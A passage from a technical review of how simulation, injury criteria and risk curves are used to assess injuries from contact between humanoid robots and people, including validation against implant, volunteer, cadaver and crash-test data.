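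Another weakness of MS-Human-700 is its rigid tendons. Son and Song trained their own model to walk, sprint and jump with stretchy and with rigid tendons. With rigid tendons it took 103 steps a minute, compared with 117 with stretchy tendons and 123 in people, and it jumped 41 centimetres instead of 54. A protective step is also a fast movement that depends on stretchy tendons, so rigid ones may distort it too. Son and Song warn that training can compensate for faulty mechanics and produce "plausible movements for the wrong reasons".

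The simulator also makes training much faster. A controller for the trunk and legs learned to walk from scratch in about 18 minutes, without copying a recording. An assessor could use that speed to train separate controllers for a strong, a weak and a slow-reacting person.

### People attached to robots, and people who do not react

Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Heuristics*, 2026) simulated a robot that follows a patient and holds them by a strap around the pelvis. Their simulated person is a skeleton without the 700 muscles, also driven by reinforcement learning. They modeled the strap as six springs and six dampers, one pair for each direction of movement or rotation, and fitted these to recordings of five healthy people. They then tested the average settings on a sixth person.

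With the fitted strap, the simulated pelvis typically moved 8.4 millimetres sideways relative to the robot, compared with 9.8 millimetres in reality. A very soft simulated strap gave 22 millimetres and a very stiff one gave 1. The strap reduced the knee's range of movement during walking by 5.4 degrees in both the fitted simulation and the experiment.

The joint angles are a weaker test than they seem. The very soft strap, which let the pelvis move more than twice as far as in reality, produced almost the same range of hip movement as the fitted one, 28.5 degrees against 28.3. The fitted stiffness is also uncertain. For vertical movement, 95 per cent of the fits lay between 377 and 39,400 newtons per metre. Yang and colleagues classify this stiffness as one that different users can share, but their criterion is that differences between people can't be distinguished from noise in the fitting.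 Two straps at opposite ends of the stiffness range could give similar movements but very different forces on the pelvis. Yang and colleagues plan to check the forces in later work.

He, Yuan and colleagues simulated a patient who lies in bed and never reacts. The patient's joints give way when the robot pushes, as an unconscious person's would. Three robot controllers had to touch, push or wash the patient's arms and abdomen. The researchers set strict force limits of 35 newtons for the arms and 21 for the abdomen, which are 35 per cent of the pain limits that Behrens and colleagues had measured. The most successful controller completed 72.9 per cent of its trials, but only 56.4 per cent while keeping the force within the limits. Another touched the patient very lightly and completed only 27.9 per cent.

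He, Yuan and colleagues criticise the ISO standard for using the same limits in every context, but their own reduction to 35 per cent is also the same for every body region and patient. They also did not systematically study how the stiffness and damping of the link between flesh and bone affect the result. For a patient who is awake, the lack of a simulated reaction matters more, because someone whose arm hurts will pull it away or tense it.

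## Turning simulated loads into an estimate of injury

A simulation produces loads, such as 302 newtons on the chest or 775 newtons in the elbow joint, but a safety assessment needs the probability and severity of injury. To estimate these, the assessor computes an injury criterion, a quantity known to track a particular injury, and looks up its value on a risk curve. The curve gives the probability of an injury of a stated severity, for example grade 3 or worse on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Car-safety researchers have built such curves for the injuries that kill people in crashes, but hardly any comparable curves exist for dislocations and torn tendons.

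### How test results become a curve

Most risk curves come from experiments on cadavers. Researchers load a specimen, record the criterion and then look for injuries. Each test shows only whether the specimen's tolerance is above or below the applied load. A skull that breaks under 5,000 newtons might also have broken under 4,000, and one that survives 3,000 might have survived more. The researchers therefore choose a formula for the curve and adjust its constants to make the observed combination of broken and intact specimens as probable as possible.

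Two formulas are common. With x for the criterion and P for the probability of injury, the logistic curve is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(a − b·x))

and the Weibull curve is

P = 1 − e^(−(x ÷ λ)^k)

The logistic curve reaches 50 per cent at x = a ÷ b, and the Weibull curve reaches 63 per cent at x = λ. A larger b or k makes the curve steeper. At zero load, the Weibull curve always gives zero probability of injury, but the logistic curve gives a positive probability that can be noticeable. This matters for robots because most of their impacts lie at the low end of the curve, where few specimens break and the estimate depends largely on the choice of formula.

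### Why a blow to the face can score almost nothing

In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers in Detroit dropped and struck the heads of cadavers and found that a skull can withstand a high acceleration briefly and a lower one for longer. The Head Injury Criterion, or HIC, which the engineer John Versace proposed in 1971, condenses this into one number:

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) · [∫a dt ÷ (t₂ − t₁)]^2.5 }

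Here a is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of a time window in seconds. The calculation averages the acceleration over the window, raises the average to the power 2.5 and multiplies the result by the window's length. The final value is the highest result for any window up to a maximum length, usually 15 or 36 milliseconds. An average of 60 g for 20 milliseconds gives 558. Twice the acceleration for half as long gives 1,577, although the head's speed changes by the same amount.

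The Head Injury Criterion takes acceleration in g, and entering it in metres per second squared gives a result about 300 times too high. Early robotics papers that used the criterion contained an error in the units, which later papers corrected.

The US road-safety agency NHTSA has published a risk curve for each grade of head injury. The one for grade 3 or worse is a logistic curve with an extra term:

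P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3.39 + 200 ÷ HIC − 0.00372·HIC))

At a HIC of 1,000, the formula gives an adult about a 53 per cent chance of at least a serious head injury. The companion curve for injuries of grade 4 or worse gives 17 per cent. The term 200 ÷ HIC makes the estimated risk fall to zero as HIC approaches zero. Without it, the formula would give a 3 per cent chance of at least a serious head injury even with no impact.

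Published curves for the same criterion can give different risks. Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, equated a HIC of 650 with a 5 per cent risk of a grade 3 or worse injury, and a HIC of 1,000 with a 20 per cent risk. The NHTSA curve gives 22 and 53 per cent for the same HIC values. An assessor who reports a probability therefore has to name the curve used.

For robots, the disagreement rarely matters because the HIC values are so low. A humanoid's arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms might hit someone in the face at 2 metres per second. With the 4.4-kilogram mass and the stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre that ISO/TS 15066 gives for the face, the spring formula yields a peak force of about 790 newtons. The head accelerates at up to 18 g, the blow lasts 17 milliseconds, and the HIC is about 10. An infinitely heavy robot at the same speed would produce an HIC of only about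 36. In this model the HIC grows with the speed to the power 2.5, so the 4-kilogram arm would need to hit at more than 10 metres per second to produce an HIC of 650.

A HIC of 10 means practically no risk of a serious brain injury from the head's straight-line acceleration. But cadaver tests with small, flat impactors put the fracture force at about 660 newtons for the upper jaw and 890 for the cheekbone, so this blow could break bones in the face. Its force is also 12 times the 65 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 permits there. Park, Haddadin and colleagues, in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, likewise object to robot designers' reliance on HIC, because no service robot of the time came near its critical values, yet such robots could bruise and cut people. Gao and Wampler (2009), in *Head injury criterion*, also stress that many other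 factors decide whether a robot is safe around people.

The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) does not work when the head is trapped. A head against a wall can hardly accelerate, so its HIC stays near zero however hard the robot presses.

Injury measures based only on the linear acceleration of the head's centre leave out its rotation. The Brain Injury Criterion, which American researchers published in 2013, divides the head's rotational speed about each axis by a critical value and combines the three results. The risk curve for an injury of grade 3 or worse is a Weibull curve with λ = 0.987 and k = 2.84. A head that nods at 28 radians per second has a criterion of 0.5 and a risk of about 13 per cent. A blow to the chin can spin the head without accelerating its centre much, so an assessor who simulates a robot's swinging arm should record both linear acceleration and rotational speed.

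Errors in the simulated contact carry over into these criteria. Halving MuJoCo's contact time constant doubled the peak force on the chest in the strike calculated earlier. If the same happens at the head, the acceleration doubles and the blow lasts half as long, so the HIC rises by a factor of 2.8. That makes no difference to the estimated risk at a HIC of 10, but at 400 it would raise the risk from 8 per cent to about 64 per cent.

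### Chest compression and broken ribs

Ribs break when the rib cage bends too far, and the organs behind it suffer when it squeezes them. Crash researchers therefore measure how far the breastbone moves towards the spine. For an adult male dummy, NHTSA's curve for a chest injury of grade 3 or worse is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(10.55 − 1.568·d^0.4612))

where d is the compression in millimetres. The chest strike at 1 metre per second, which exceeded the transient force limit slightly, compressed the chest by 12 millimetres. The curve gives a risk of about 0.4 per cent. Both results can be right, because the curve counts only serious injuries.

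For a tenth of the energy of the falling 35-kilogram robot going into someone's chest, the spring model gave a force of 930 newtons, which compresses the chest by 37 millimetres. On the curve, this corresponds to a risk of about 10 per cent. This is a rough figure because d is the compression of a dummy's chest, which is stiffer than a person's. The 12 centimetres calculated for the full energy is far beyond the range of the curve. The curve also describes loads that last a fraction of a second. Crash curves do not cover a robot that comes to rest on a person's chest, which may stop them breathing without breaking a rib.

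With a finite-element model, the assessor can look up the probability that each rib breaks at its simulated strain and then combine the probabilities. Suppose each of the 24 ribs has a 2 per cent chance of breaking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38 per cent. The chance that at least two break is 8 per cent, and the chance that at least three break is 1 per cent. One broken rib is a grade 1 injury, two are grade 2, and three or more are usually grade 3. In this example an injury is fairly likely but a serious one is unlikely, so a probability of injury means little unless the severity is also stated.

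### Stress in the skin

Park and colleagues developed a model for the bruises and cuts that the Head Injury Criterion misses. It treats the head as a skull with 3 millimetres of scalp and the robot as a ball with a layer of padding. All of them resist like springs that stiffen as they compress, and the force gives the compressive stress in the middle of the contact. At the rim, the skin stretches instead, with a tension of

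tension = compressive stress × (1 − 2ν) ÷ 3

Here ν describes how much the tissue bulges sideways when squeezed. Park and colleagues use 0.42 for the scalp, which makes the tension about 5 per cent of the compressive stress. They assume that skin tears at a tension of 1 megapascal, so the compressive stress must reach almost 19 megapascals, or 1,900 newtons per square centimetre, to tear it. That is more than 14 times the 130 newtons per square centimetre that ISO/TS 15066 permits on the forehead. For bruises, they use a threshold of 2.52 joules of energy transferred per square centimetre of contact.

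They then looked for padding that would keep a 2-metre-per-second impact from a 10-kilogram robot with a 1.5-centimetre edge radius below both thresholds. Very stiff padding produced high stress from the start, while very soft padding was harmless until the impact crushed it flat and the stress rose sharply. The best stiffness was about 27 megapascals, roughly that of a polystyrene foam. A 10-millimetre layer of this stiffness prevented cuts but not bruises. A 15-millimetre layer reduced the energy to 2.26 joules per square centimetre, just under the threshold. The silicone or upholstery foam that makes a humanoid pleasant to touch is much softer, so by this calculation a thin layer of it would do little in a fast collision.

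The simulated forces closely matched those from cadaver head impacts until the skull broke. Those experiments recorded force but not the stress in the skin, so the agreement supports the calculation of force better than the calculation of stress. For the padded impacts, the researchers chose the properties of the padding to fit the measured curves, which accounts for part of the agreement. The two thresholds are single numbers without an injury-risk curve, so an assessor can use them to compare two kinds of padding but not to estimate how many people out of 100 would bruise.

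### A finger bent by light and heavy robots

When a blow bends a joint, its direction matters as much as its force. In *Biomechanical modeling of human-robot accident scenarios*, Asad, Rasheed and colleagues (2023) built a finite-element model of the bone and soft tissue in an adult hand and index finger. They first simulated contacts under the conditions of ISO/TS 15066, then contacts at higher speeds and with heavier robots. From the stresses, strains and contact forces, they estimated the highest acceptable speed for three sizes of industrial arm and three ways of bending the finger. The table gives these speeds in metres per second.

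| Effective mass of the robot | Finger bent backwards | Finger bent towards the palm | Finger bent sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 kilograms | 1.52 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 7.2 kilograms | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| 14.4 kilograms | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.80 |

Asad and colleagues conclude that heavy robots should move at no more than 80 per cent of the speed allowed for light ones. With the transient limit of 280 newtons, the two-mass model of a free hand gives a much smaller reduction of 6 per cent, from 1.43 metres per second for the lightest robot to 1.35 for the heaviest. If the hand were held in place, the permitted speed would fall by half. The simulated finger falls between these two cases, plausibly because it is free at the tip but anchored at the knuckle, so a heavy robot bends it for longer.

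Direction affects the speed limit more than mass does. Bending the finger sideways instead of backwards lowers the limit by about a third, whereas quadrupling the mass lowers it by 15 to 21 per cent. For the heaviest robot, all three limits are below the formula's 1.35 metres per second, and the sideways limit is 40 per cent below it. These speeds come from a single model and depend on the tissue strengths it assumes. The model treats finger joints as springs whose resistance rises by the same amount with each degree of bending, so it does not represent the muscles of a person who is gripping something.

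### A pull on the wrist that passes the force check

Suppose a humanoid grips someone's wrist and pulls at right angles to the arm with 100 newtons. ISO/TS 15066 allows up to 160 newtons on the lower arm for lasting contact, so the pull meets the standard if the grip pressure is also low enough. If the arm is straight, the wrist is about 0.55 metres from the shoulder, and the pull exerts a torque of 100 × 0.55 = 55 newton-metres at the shoulder.

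Whether this torque is dangerous depends on the position of the arm. If the person holds it out in front and the robot pulls down, resisting the 55 newton-metres takes as much strength as holding a 10-kilogram weight at arm's length, which many people cannot do. Reference data on strength in this posture often come from small, fit groups, such as the 14 healthy men tested at eight arm heights in *Maximum Shoulder Torque and Muscle Activation During Standing Arm Flexion* (Aronis, Kurz and colleagues, 2025). Women are typically weaker at the shoulder, and *Sex differences in strength at the shoulder*, a systematic review, puts their strength in raising the arm sideways at roughly 40 to 80 per cent of men's. But if the person gives way, the arm sinks to their side and no joint reaches the end of its range. The danger here is in resisting, because the muscles pull about 4 centimetres from the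 joint's centre and need almost 1,400 newtons of force to hold the arm up, which a damaged tendon may not withstand.

Now suppose the person's upper arm is out to the side at shoulder height, with the elbow bent and the forearm pointing up, as if about to throw a ball. The robot again pulls the wrist backwards with 100 newtons. This now twists the upper arm about its own axis, and the lever is only the length of the forearm, about 0.25 metres, so the torque is 25 newton-metres, less than half as much as before.

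*Rotational strength, range of motion, and function in people with unaffected shoulders* (Roy, MacDermid and colleagues, 2009) measured how strongly people can resist such a twist, though with the upper arm raised only 45 degrees. Men averaged 45.2 newton-metres and women 20.7. If strength is normally distributed, about one man in ten and seven women in ten could not resist 25 newton-metres. Their arm would turn backwards, but an upright forearm leaves it almost no room to turn. Starting with the forearm pointing straight ahead, people in the study could turn the arm back about 88 degrees on average, and an upright forearm is already at 90. The ligaments at the front of the shoulder and the rim of the socket then have to stop the movement.

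Forward dislocations commonly happen in this position, according to *A new circle method for measuring humeral torsion on MRI-scans*. In *A Biomechanical Comparison of Two Techniques of Latarjet Procedure in Cadaveric Shoulders*, surgeons removed the front of the socket in 14 cadaver shoulders to imitate a bone defect, then hung weights from the upper arm until the joint dislocated. This took 9 to 17 kilograms, and four of the shoulders dislocated at less than 100 newtons. After repair, the joints withstood 28 to 39 kilograms, or about 275 to 380 newtons. An intact shoulder is presumably closer in strength to the repaired ones, and living muscles would add some protection. But a pull that passes the force check could dislocate the shoulder of someone with an old injury of this kind.

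In this example, the smaller torque is more dangerous. An assessor can see this from a body model, which tracks each joint's angle and torque together, but only by checking the joint's remaining range of motion as well as the torque.

The force needed to dislocate an elbow also depends on the joint's position. *Biomechanical investigation of elbow dislocation* reports that dislocating a straight baboon elbow took an average of 488 newtons. Bent by 30 to 45 degrees, the joint withstood 1,030 newtons with the palm up and 1,960 with the palm down. At 90 degrees, the upper-arm bone broke before the elbow dislocated. The numbers for baboons do not apply to people, but a fourfold difference between positions of the same joint suggests that a single force limit for the elbow would be either far too strict or too lenient most of the time.

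### A robot physiotherapist that limits tendon strain

The muscles of the rotator cuff hold the ball of the upper arm in its shallow socket, and their tendons tear often. The closest existing work to a robot that acts on loads inside the body comes from Delft University of Technology. Belli, van Melis and colleagues (2024), in *Biomechanics-Aware Trajectory Optimization for Online Navigation during Robotic Physiotherapy*, present a robot that moves a patient's arm along paths that spare these tendons. The criterion is tendon strain, the percentage by which a tendon is longer than its slack length:

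strain = (length − slack length) ÷ slack length × 100

The method starts from an OpenSim model of the shoulder with 22 muscles, which the team scales to the patient. Before treatment, they compute the strain in the four rotator cuff tendons for a grid of arm positions. The resulting map shows the highest strain in any of the four tendons for each direction and height of the arm. They make separate maps for different twists of the upper arm and levels of muscle activity. The planner then searches the map for a route to the target position that keeps strain and acceleration low.

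Strain also depends on whether the patient tenses the muscles, but electrodes on the skin cannot measure activity in muscles this deep. The robot therefore estimates that activity 20 times a second from the position of the arm and the force at the elbow brace. It then picks the matching map and plans a new route about 10 times a second. Computing the tendon strains beforehand and simplifying the equations for the skeleton's movement made this speed possible. A one-second route takes 0.12 seconds to compute, compared with 8.5 seconds when the planner queries OpenSim directly.

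Belli and colleagues tested the system on one healthy volunteer. With the volunteer relaxed, the arm moved through regions of the map with at most 2 per cent strain. Accelerations and peak forces were lower than under an earlier planner that ignored the arm's dynamics. When the volunteer tried to twist the arm outwards against the robot, the estimated activity of one cuff muscle rose and the robot chose a route about 10 degrees different.

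This shows that a robot can use a musculoskeletal model while it is touching someone, which is faster than most assessors would need. The strains may still be wrong, and Belli and colleagues say they must be validated thoroughly across the shoulder's range of motion before the robot treats patients. The estimate of muscle activity follows the least-effort rule, so it will probably be too low for a nervous patient. The 2 per cent figure marks a region of low strain. Healthy tendons usually tear at several times that strain and healing ones tear at lower strains, but no curve links the strain in a cuff tendon to the probability of a new tear.

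A newer method, in *Curve-Induced Dynamical Systems on Riemannian Manifolds and Lie Groups* (2026), draws a closed curve around the high-strain region of such a map. When the patient's arm approaches the curve, the robot pushes it away, which also lets the patient feel where the region begins.

The rigid tendons of MS-Human-700 always have zero strain, so an assessor who wants to repeat the calculation needs an OpenSim model, a simulator like that of Son and Song, or a finite-element body. *An investigation of tendon strains in jersey finger injury load cases* uses a finite-element body with active muscles to study jersey finger, a sports injury. Something forces the fingertip straight while the muscle is bending it, and the tendon tears off the bone. A robot hand that wrenches an object out of someone's grip could load a finger in the same way.

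### Moving the arm of an unconscious person

An unconscious person does not resist or brace, which removes the hardest part of the calculation. *Finding Biomechanically Safe Trajectories for Robot Manipulation of the Human Body* (Peiros, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner for rescue robots that have to move a casualty's arm before they can carry the person away. Because a muscle model would be too slow, the planner treats the arm as two heavy links that the robot holds at the wrist. It rejects any movement that would put more than 150 newtons of force on the shoulder, or more than 400 newtons of force or 10 newton-metres of torque on the elbow.

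The 150-newton shoulder limit comes from a study of how much force dislocates a reverse artificial shoulder, in which surgeons swap the ball and the socket. A natural shoulder has a different shape and different ligaments. The limit also applies to the total force in any direction, so it includes the force with which muscles press the ball into the socket, which helps hold the joint together. That force reaches several hundred newtons when a healthy person raises an arm. Peiros and colleagues had no measured injury threshold for the elbow, so they calculated the 400-newton limit from the strength of a shoulder tendon. That strength was 2.8 newtons per square millimetre with a standard deviation of 0.7, so a tendon one standard deviation weaker would reduce the limit to 300 newtons.

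The calculation also has 13 unknown forces and torques but only 12 equations, so Peiros and colleagues added an assumption about how the shoulder and elbow share the vertical load. They tried three versions on a movement that lifts the arm from beside the body until it points upwards. The forces stayed within the limits when the two joints shared the load according to the angle of the arm, but exceeded them when one joint carried the whole vertical load. The result therefore depended on an assumption that nobody had checked inside a living shoulder.

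In a trial with a real arm, the shared-load version came closest to the joint forces that the team calculated from the robot's measurements. The robot needed very little force, possibly because the conscious volunteer helped a little. Since the comparison values came from the same equations and not from a sensor in the joint, the trial does not establish how the joints share the load.

### Injuries that still lack a curve

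The table lists what an assessor can use for the main injuries that contact with a humanoid might cause.

| Injury | Criterion | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severe head injury from a free blow | Head Injury Criterion, Brain Injury Criterion | Risk curves from car research, uncertain at low loads |
| Fracture of the face or skull | Peak force | Fracture forces from cadavers, curves for only some bones |
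| Broken ribs | Chest compression, strain in each rib | Risk curves from car research |
| Fracture of the lower spine | Strain in the spongy bone | Curve from 124 cadaver tests, built into SAFER HBM |
| Broken hip after a fall | Force on the hip divided by the strength of the bone | Fracture forces from cadavers, which differ severalfold between people |
| Torn spleen or liver | Force on the abdomen or pressure inside it | Curves for seat belts and steering wheels, doubtful for a robot's foot |
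| Bruise or cut | Energy per area, tension in the skin | Single thresholds |
| Dislocated shoulder or elbow | Torque or force, with its direction and the joint's position | A few loads from cadavers and animals |
| Torn rotator cuff | Tendon strain | A cautious limit on strain |

If no injury risk curve exists, the assessor can divide the simulated load by the lowest published load that caused the injury. A ratio well below 1 is reassuring if the published tests used the same joint position and load direction as the simulation. The ratio is not a probability, so the assessor should not multiply it by the frequency of the contact.

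Filling the gaps would take many specimens. If researchers applied a load to 14 intact shoulders and none dislocated, the true risk at that load could still be as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the risk is below 1 per cent, they would need to test about 300 shoulders with no dislocations, and another 300 for each additional arm position.

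## Testing the model against measurements

An assessor who looks up the wrong load on a risk curve gets the wrong injury risk. For loads inside the body, the assessor relies on a simulation, so it matters how closely such simulations have matched measurements. The table lists the five kinds of measurement researchers use, from the weakest test of an injury prediction to the strongest.

| Quantity compared | How researchers measure it | What may still be wrong if it matches |
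|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | Cameras and markers on the skin | Almost every force inside the body |
| Muscle activity | Electrodes on the skin | Deep muscles, and how hard each muscle pulls |
| Contact force | Sensor on the robot or in the floor | How the load divides among muscles and joints |
| Joint load | Sensor inside an artificial joint | Whether that load injures anyone |
| Injury | Scan or dissection after the test | Whether a living person would suffer the same injury |

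A model that matches the measurements in one row may not match those in the rows below it. The walking controllers of Wei and colleagues matched one man's joint angles and ground forces while using clearly different muscle patterns, and Zuo and colleagues checked their model of walking and recovering from pushes mainly on joint angles. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the researchers adjusted the model to fit the same measurements, so validation requires measurements that were not used to build the model.

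### Knees with force sensors

A few patients have an artificial knee that contains force sensors. *Grand challenge competition to predict in vivo knee loads* (2012) introduced a yearly contest made possible by these implants. Research teams received recordings of one patient's movement, ground forces and muscle signals, and had to predict the force on the inner and outer halves of the knee during two walks without seeing the implant's readings.

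*Update on Grand Challenge Competition to Predict in Vivo Knee Loads* (Kinney, Besier and colleagues, 2013) covers the competition's 2010, 2011 and 2012 rounds. The winners' root-mean-square error, a kind of average over the whole step, ranged from 229 to 312 newtons for the inner half of the knee and from 238 to 326 newtons for the outer half. These errors equal between a third and nearly half of the body weight of a 70-kilogram person. Four teams completed the sixth and last round, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which published their papers in 2016.

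In *The Capacity of Generic Musculoskeletal Simulations to Predict Knee Joint Loading*, Imani Nejad, Khalili and colleagues (2020) judged that the methods became much more sophisticated during the contest but the predictions hardly improved. They ran a broader test on six other patients, who walked and squatted. Their OpenSim model had 80 muscle-tendon units, and they chose the muscle forces by the usual least-effort rule. The table gives forces as multiples of body weight. R² is 1 if the simulated force rises and falls exactly in step with the measured force.

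| | Walking | Squatting |
|---|---|---|
| Peak knee force, simulated | 2.64 | 4.59 |
| Peak knee force, measured | 2.36 | 2.60 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.48 | 1.06 |
| R² | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The squat is closer to what a care robot deals with, because a person being helped out of a chair also starts with bent hips and knees. Here the simulated peak was 77 per cent too high. Imani Nejad and colleagues trace the error to the hamstrings, which the least-effort rule activated to steady the hip. The hamstrings also bend the knee, so the muscles at the front of the thigh had to pull harder to counteract them, and the two together squeezed the joint. Electrodes showed that the patients' hamstrings did very little. In the elbow example, the least-effort rule gave too low a joint load because it left the triceps slack. An assessor therefore cannot assume that the error is always in the same direction.

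The patients also tensed their thigh muscles more when standing after the squat than when standing before it. Their posture and joint torques were the same both times, but the implants recorded about 5 per cent more force after the squat. The simulation gave the same muscle activity before and after because its inputs were the same. A person who stiffens in a robot's grip would cause the same kind of error, probably a much larger one.

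Researchers who distrust a model's absolute values often use it only for comparisons, and an assessor might do the same to choose between two robot designs. These comparisons can also be wrong. For all six patients, the model predicted a higher knee load in squatting than in walking, but the implants measured about the same peak load in both. The model also ranked the patients incorrectly by their peak load in walking.

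Better anatomy and muscle recordings make the estimates somewhat more accurate. Princelle, Viceconti and Davico (2025), in *EMG-Informed Neuromusculoskeletal Simulations Increase the Accuracy of the Estimation of Knee Joint*, built models of four contest patients from medical scans. With the least-effort rule, the error in total knee force ranged from 0.24 to 0.56 times body weight, depending on the walk. With electrode signals guiding the muscle forces, the error ranged from 0.23 to 0.42 times body weight, and the improvement was clearest while the foot was on the ground. In some walks, the recordings increased the error. The method requires electrodes on the person, so an assessor could use it in a rehearsal with volunteers but not for a passer-by.

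Implant readings come from elderly people doing everyday things such as walking and climbing stairs, as *Review of Modelling Techniques for In Vivo Muscle Force Estimation* notes, so they don't include impacts. Besides knees, the public OrthoLoad database covers hips, shoulders and spines, according to *Musculoskeletal Modeling of the Wrist via a Multi Body Simulation*. The shoulder data would be the most useful for robots that pull people by the arm, but nobody seems to have published readings taken while a robot was pulling a patient. Children do not have such implants, so *Multi-level personalization of neuromusculoskeletal models* could only check that their simulated knee loads stayed within the range that implants had recorded in 11 patients, from 0 to 3.4 times body weight. A fairly bad model could also pass that check.

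### Volunteers in braking cars

Models that react to a disturbance need a different test, and most of the evidence comes from car passengers. *Predicting occupant head displacements in evasive maneuvers* (Larsson, Iraeus and colleagues, 2024) compared the finite-element body model SAFER HBM with male volunteers in the passenger seat of a Volvo that braked at up to 11 metres per second squared or changed lanes sharply. With the better of two neck controllers, the model scored between 0.93 and 0.98 for the main movement of the head on a standard measure of how similar two curves are, where 1 is a perfect match. For rotations and for movement in other directions, the match ranged from poor to excellent. The model's average neck muscle activity was within one standard deviation of the volunteers'.

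These are good results for posture and muscle activity, though nobody measured the forces inside the volunteers' necks. Larsson and colleagues had also tuned the controller on the same manoeuvres, so the scores show that the model can reproduce these volunteers' reactions, but not how well it would predict someone else's reaction to a different disturbance.

Most such models are least reliable for head rotation. Larsson and colleagues found that developers had often reported only how far the head moved, or had matched its straight-line movement better than its rotation. The Brain Injury Criterion depends on rotation, so a low value from one of these models is weaker evidence of safety than a low Head Injury Criterion value.

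*Responses of Vehicular Occupants During Emergency Braking and Aggressive Lane-Change Maneuvers* recommends that models reproduce the differences between volunteers as well as their average response, because the unusual reactions may be the dangerous ones. It also reports that volunteers seemed to keep their eyes on the road instead of simply holding their posture, while most neck controllers are designed to return the head to its original position.

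### Why severe injuries need substitutes

In a robot test, volunteers stop when they feel slight pain. The harshest tests on living people that modellers still use come from the US Naval Biodynamics Laboratory, which strapped volunteers to a sled and accelerated it at up to 15 g. According to *The Influence of Neck Muscle Activation on Head and Neck Injuries*, the volunteers were young, well-trained marines, and their speed changed by more than 17 metres per second. They were all men, and *Neck Motion and Injuries of Small Females and Midsize Males* notes that researchers cannot repeat these tests under modern rules. To observe a fracture or a torn ligament, researchers have to use a cadaver or an animal.

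Cadavers have no muscle tension. In 1987, a team in Heidelberg put cadavers through similar sled tests. At 15 g, the cadavers' heads moved and rotated further than the volunteers' had. All five cadavers with usable data had neck spine injuries, and three of the five had been tested at about 23 g. The team had injected formaldehyde into the neck muscles to imitate muscle tone, which makes the comparison with volunteers harder to interpret.

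The newer tests, published in January 2026, used the bodies of six small women and three average-sized men who had died aged 62 to 76. Each body underwent a 3 g impact, then an 8 g impact. Two of the women and none of the men had neck injuries. The women's heads moved less than the men's, the opposite of the pattern in living volunteers. The men and women also differed in body size, but the reversal fits the idea that stronger muscles help living men hold their heads back.

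Old bones break more easily, so a risk curve from elderly cadavers probably overstates the danger to a young warehouse worker, though it may be about right for nursing home residents. Cadavers are a fair test of a model with its muscles switched off, which is also the right model for an unconscious person. An assessor could check the passive body against cadavers, then the muscles against volunteers.

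Crash-test dummies give repeatable readings but do not react, and engineers designed them for medium to severe impacts, as *Estimating the Effects of Awareness on Neck-Muscle Loading in Frontal Impacts* notes. Many contacts with a humanoid are milder.

### Robots against dummies

In *Collision Analysis and Safety Evaluation using a Collision Model*, Mansfeld and Haddadin simulated blunt collisions between a simplified robot and a multibody human model. They wanted to extend an injury database built by dropping weights on pig tissue, because a simulation can cover any robot mass and speed. To check the simulation, they compared its force on the forehead with measurements taken when two real robots struck a crash-test dummy, on a chart covering speeds from 0.5 to 4 metres per second.

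For the KUKA KR6, a heavy industrial arm, the simulation gave forces from 1.13 to 5.13 kilonewtons, and the dummy recorded 0.78 to 5.01. The simulated force was 45 per cent too high in the weakest impact and 2 per cent too high in the strongest. For the LWR-III, a lightweight arm from the German Aerospace Center, the simulation gave 0.89 to 2.54 kilonewtons, three and a half to five times the measured 0.18 to 0.73.

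Mansfeld and Haddadin correctly call the estimate mostly conservative, but the error is largest for the arm that most resembles a humanoid's. Because force is proportional to speed in the spring formula, an assessor who trusted the simulation would slow such an arm to between a fifth and a third of the speed that the dummy's readings would allow. The test checks only contact force on a dummy. It does not check the 4-kilonewton fracture threshold on the chart, which comes from the literature.

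*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) reports the crash tests most relevant to walking robots. The tests used Qolo, a wheeled robot that carries people who cannot use their legs. It weighed 60 kilograms empty and 133 with a dummy on board. At a Swiss car-crash facility, the researchers drove it into a 15-kilogram child dummy and an 81.5-kilogram adult dummy, with a nylon plate as the striking surface. The table shows results for the loaded robot, with serious injury again meaning grade 3 or worse.

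| Result | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head: Head Injury Criterion | 10 | 44 | 549 |
| Child's chest: risk of serious injury | Not significant | Not significant | 51% |
| Adult's shin: risk of fracture | 8% | 15% | 33% |

The head impact at 3.1 metres per second carried a 14 per cent risk of serious head injury. That speed is the sum of the robot's speed and the child's, so an impact reaches it when a child runs towards a robot moving at only 1.6 metres per second.

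The head results also test the spring model. With a linear spring, the Head Injury Criterion grows with speed to the power 2.5, so a value of 10 at 1 metre per second should become about 170 at 3.1 metres per second, but the value measured with the dummy was 549. A head evidently stiffens as the blow compresses it, so an assessor who uses a linear spring to extrapolate from slow tests will underestimate the criterion in fast impacts.

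Paez-Granados and Billard fitted a stiffening-spring model to data from their head-impact tests. The model's error in the Head Injury Criterion was 32 per cent at the lowest speed and about 6 per cent at the two higher speeds. They measured these errors on the same impacts they had used to fit the model, so the small errors do not validate it. When the researchers used the model to compare materials, it predicted that a rubber cover would lower the criterion by up to 93 per cent. This agrees with earlier studies of playground surfaces, but all their own impact tests used nylon.

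Mass mattered less than speed. The empty robot compressed the child dummy's chest by 23.4 millimetres and the loaded one by 27.6, for risks of 32 and 51 per cent. On the previous section's curve for an adult male dummy, 27.6 millimetres corresponds to a risk of only about 4 per cent. Most of the difference comes from converting adult data to a child's body, which is necessary because there are too few recorded injuries to build a curve for children. The child dummy's chest is also stiffer than a real child's. The dummy had no sensor in its belly, so the test could not have detected the main danger in a kick like the one in Xinjiang.

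After the collision, the dummies fell on concrete. In 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy and 1 of 3 with the adult dummy, the fall alone would probably have caused a serious head injury, and the speed of the collision made little difference. If the shoulder landed first, the head was safe. Paez-Granados and Billard add that a dummy cannot show whether a person would have fallen, because it does not try to keep its balance.

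### A mechanical arm, pig feet and a motorised shoulder

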